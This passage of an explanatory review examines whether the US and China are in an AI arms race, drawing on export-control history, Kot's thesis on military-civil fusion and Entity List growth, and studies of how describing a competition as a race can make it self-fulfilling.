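| 1971 to 1989 | A partner against the Soviet Union | Little at first, more after economic reform | Much looser, with some military sales |
| 1990s and 2000s | A growing military concern | More separate | Looser for civilian buyers than for military ones |
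| Under Xi Jinping | A rival | Less separate | Increasingly strict |

US export rules in the 1990s depended on distinguishing civilian buyers from military ones. American companies could sell Chinese civilian customers computers rated at up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, but the limit for military customers was 2,000 million. Under Xi, China pursued military-civil fusion, a policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. The US then added many more Chinese companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations. Kot used a language model to sort the official reasons for each listing and found that the number of Chinese entities listed for supporting military uses in China rose from 132 to 712 between May 2019 and March 2025. This rise accounted for about two-thirds of the total increase in Chinese listings.

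In October 2022 Washington went further and restricted advanced chip exports to all buyers in China. An update a year later mentioned China's policy of military-civil fusion. This is good evidence that the Chinese policy influenced the American one, because the change in the rules matches the stated concern. Controls on individual buyers stop making sense if officials can no longer tell which buyers are military.

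But hostility could explain much of the same history. In 1971 Washington relaxed its embargo because it wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, even though the Chinese state still controlled most of the economy. The 1990s fit Kot's theory better. Military relations worsened after the Tiananmen crackdown and during the Taiwan Strait crisis, yet trade in technology became freer as Chinese companies seemed to gain independence. But Washington also had a commercial reason to relax the rules, since European companies would have taken the sales that American ones gave up.

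Kot acknowledges that hostility might cause both the controls and the belief that Chinese companies serve the army. To address this, Kot proposes comparing two periods when Washington was equally hostile to China but could distinguish civilian from military technology more easily in one than in the other. Kot warns that such a pair may not exist.

The official reasons for the listings are not always reliable either. When the US added Huawei to the list in 2019, it mainly cited breaches of sanctions on Iran, but it also wanted concessions in trade talks. The Pentagon later removed the phone maker Xiaomi and the laser-sensor maker Hesai from a separate list of Chinese military companies after they took legal action. Some analysts think it did so to avoid revealing intelligence in court, so the removals don't prove that the listings were wrong.

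Kot's thesis examines only how Washington saw China, mostly through English-language sources. Kot chose this direction partly because American views had changed more over time. Chinese suspicion of the United States seemed steadier, which makes a Chinese reaction harder to detect by the same method, because a researcher can't check whether policy changes with suspicion that hardly varies.

There are signs of a reaction on the Chinese side, however. Kot quotes Elsa Kania's finding that China based its military-civil fusion partly on a close study of the American defence industry. Together with the procurement records, this suggests a chain of responses in which China imitated American links between companies and the armed forces, Washington responded with wider export controls, and PLA buyers turned to shell companies to get American chips. There is some evidence for each step, and together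 the steps make a stronger case for action and reaction than mutual fear does. But they concern access to companies and chips, and don't show that either country built an AI weapon because the other had one.

Of the four main studies, only Kot's compares how one country behaved under different conditions, the minimum a causal claim needs. Scharre compared a budget share with a definition of an arms race, and Karaca compared spending trends with one. Shkurti Özdemir compared the two countries with each other, but both have been exposed to the rivalry and the technology throughout.

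### When talk of a race affects policy

Scharre advised governments not to claim there is an AI arms race, because rivals might respond by cutting corners on safety. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that calling the competition a race influences budgets, military planning and industrial policy. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge warns in its introduction to a collection of essays that the idea of a race can be self-fulfilling. In one of the essays, the historian Lawrence Freedman describes how states can get stuck in competitions driven as much by domestic pressure as by any real need.

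If they are right, a false claim of a race could become true. Suppose American officials raise AI spending because they wrongly believe that China is racing, and China then raises its spending in response. After several years, both countries might pass Wallace's test. Only China's increase would be a response to something the other side had done, but no one could tell this from the spending figures alone.
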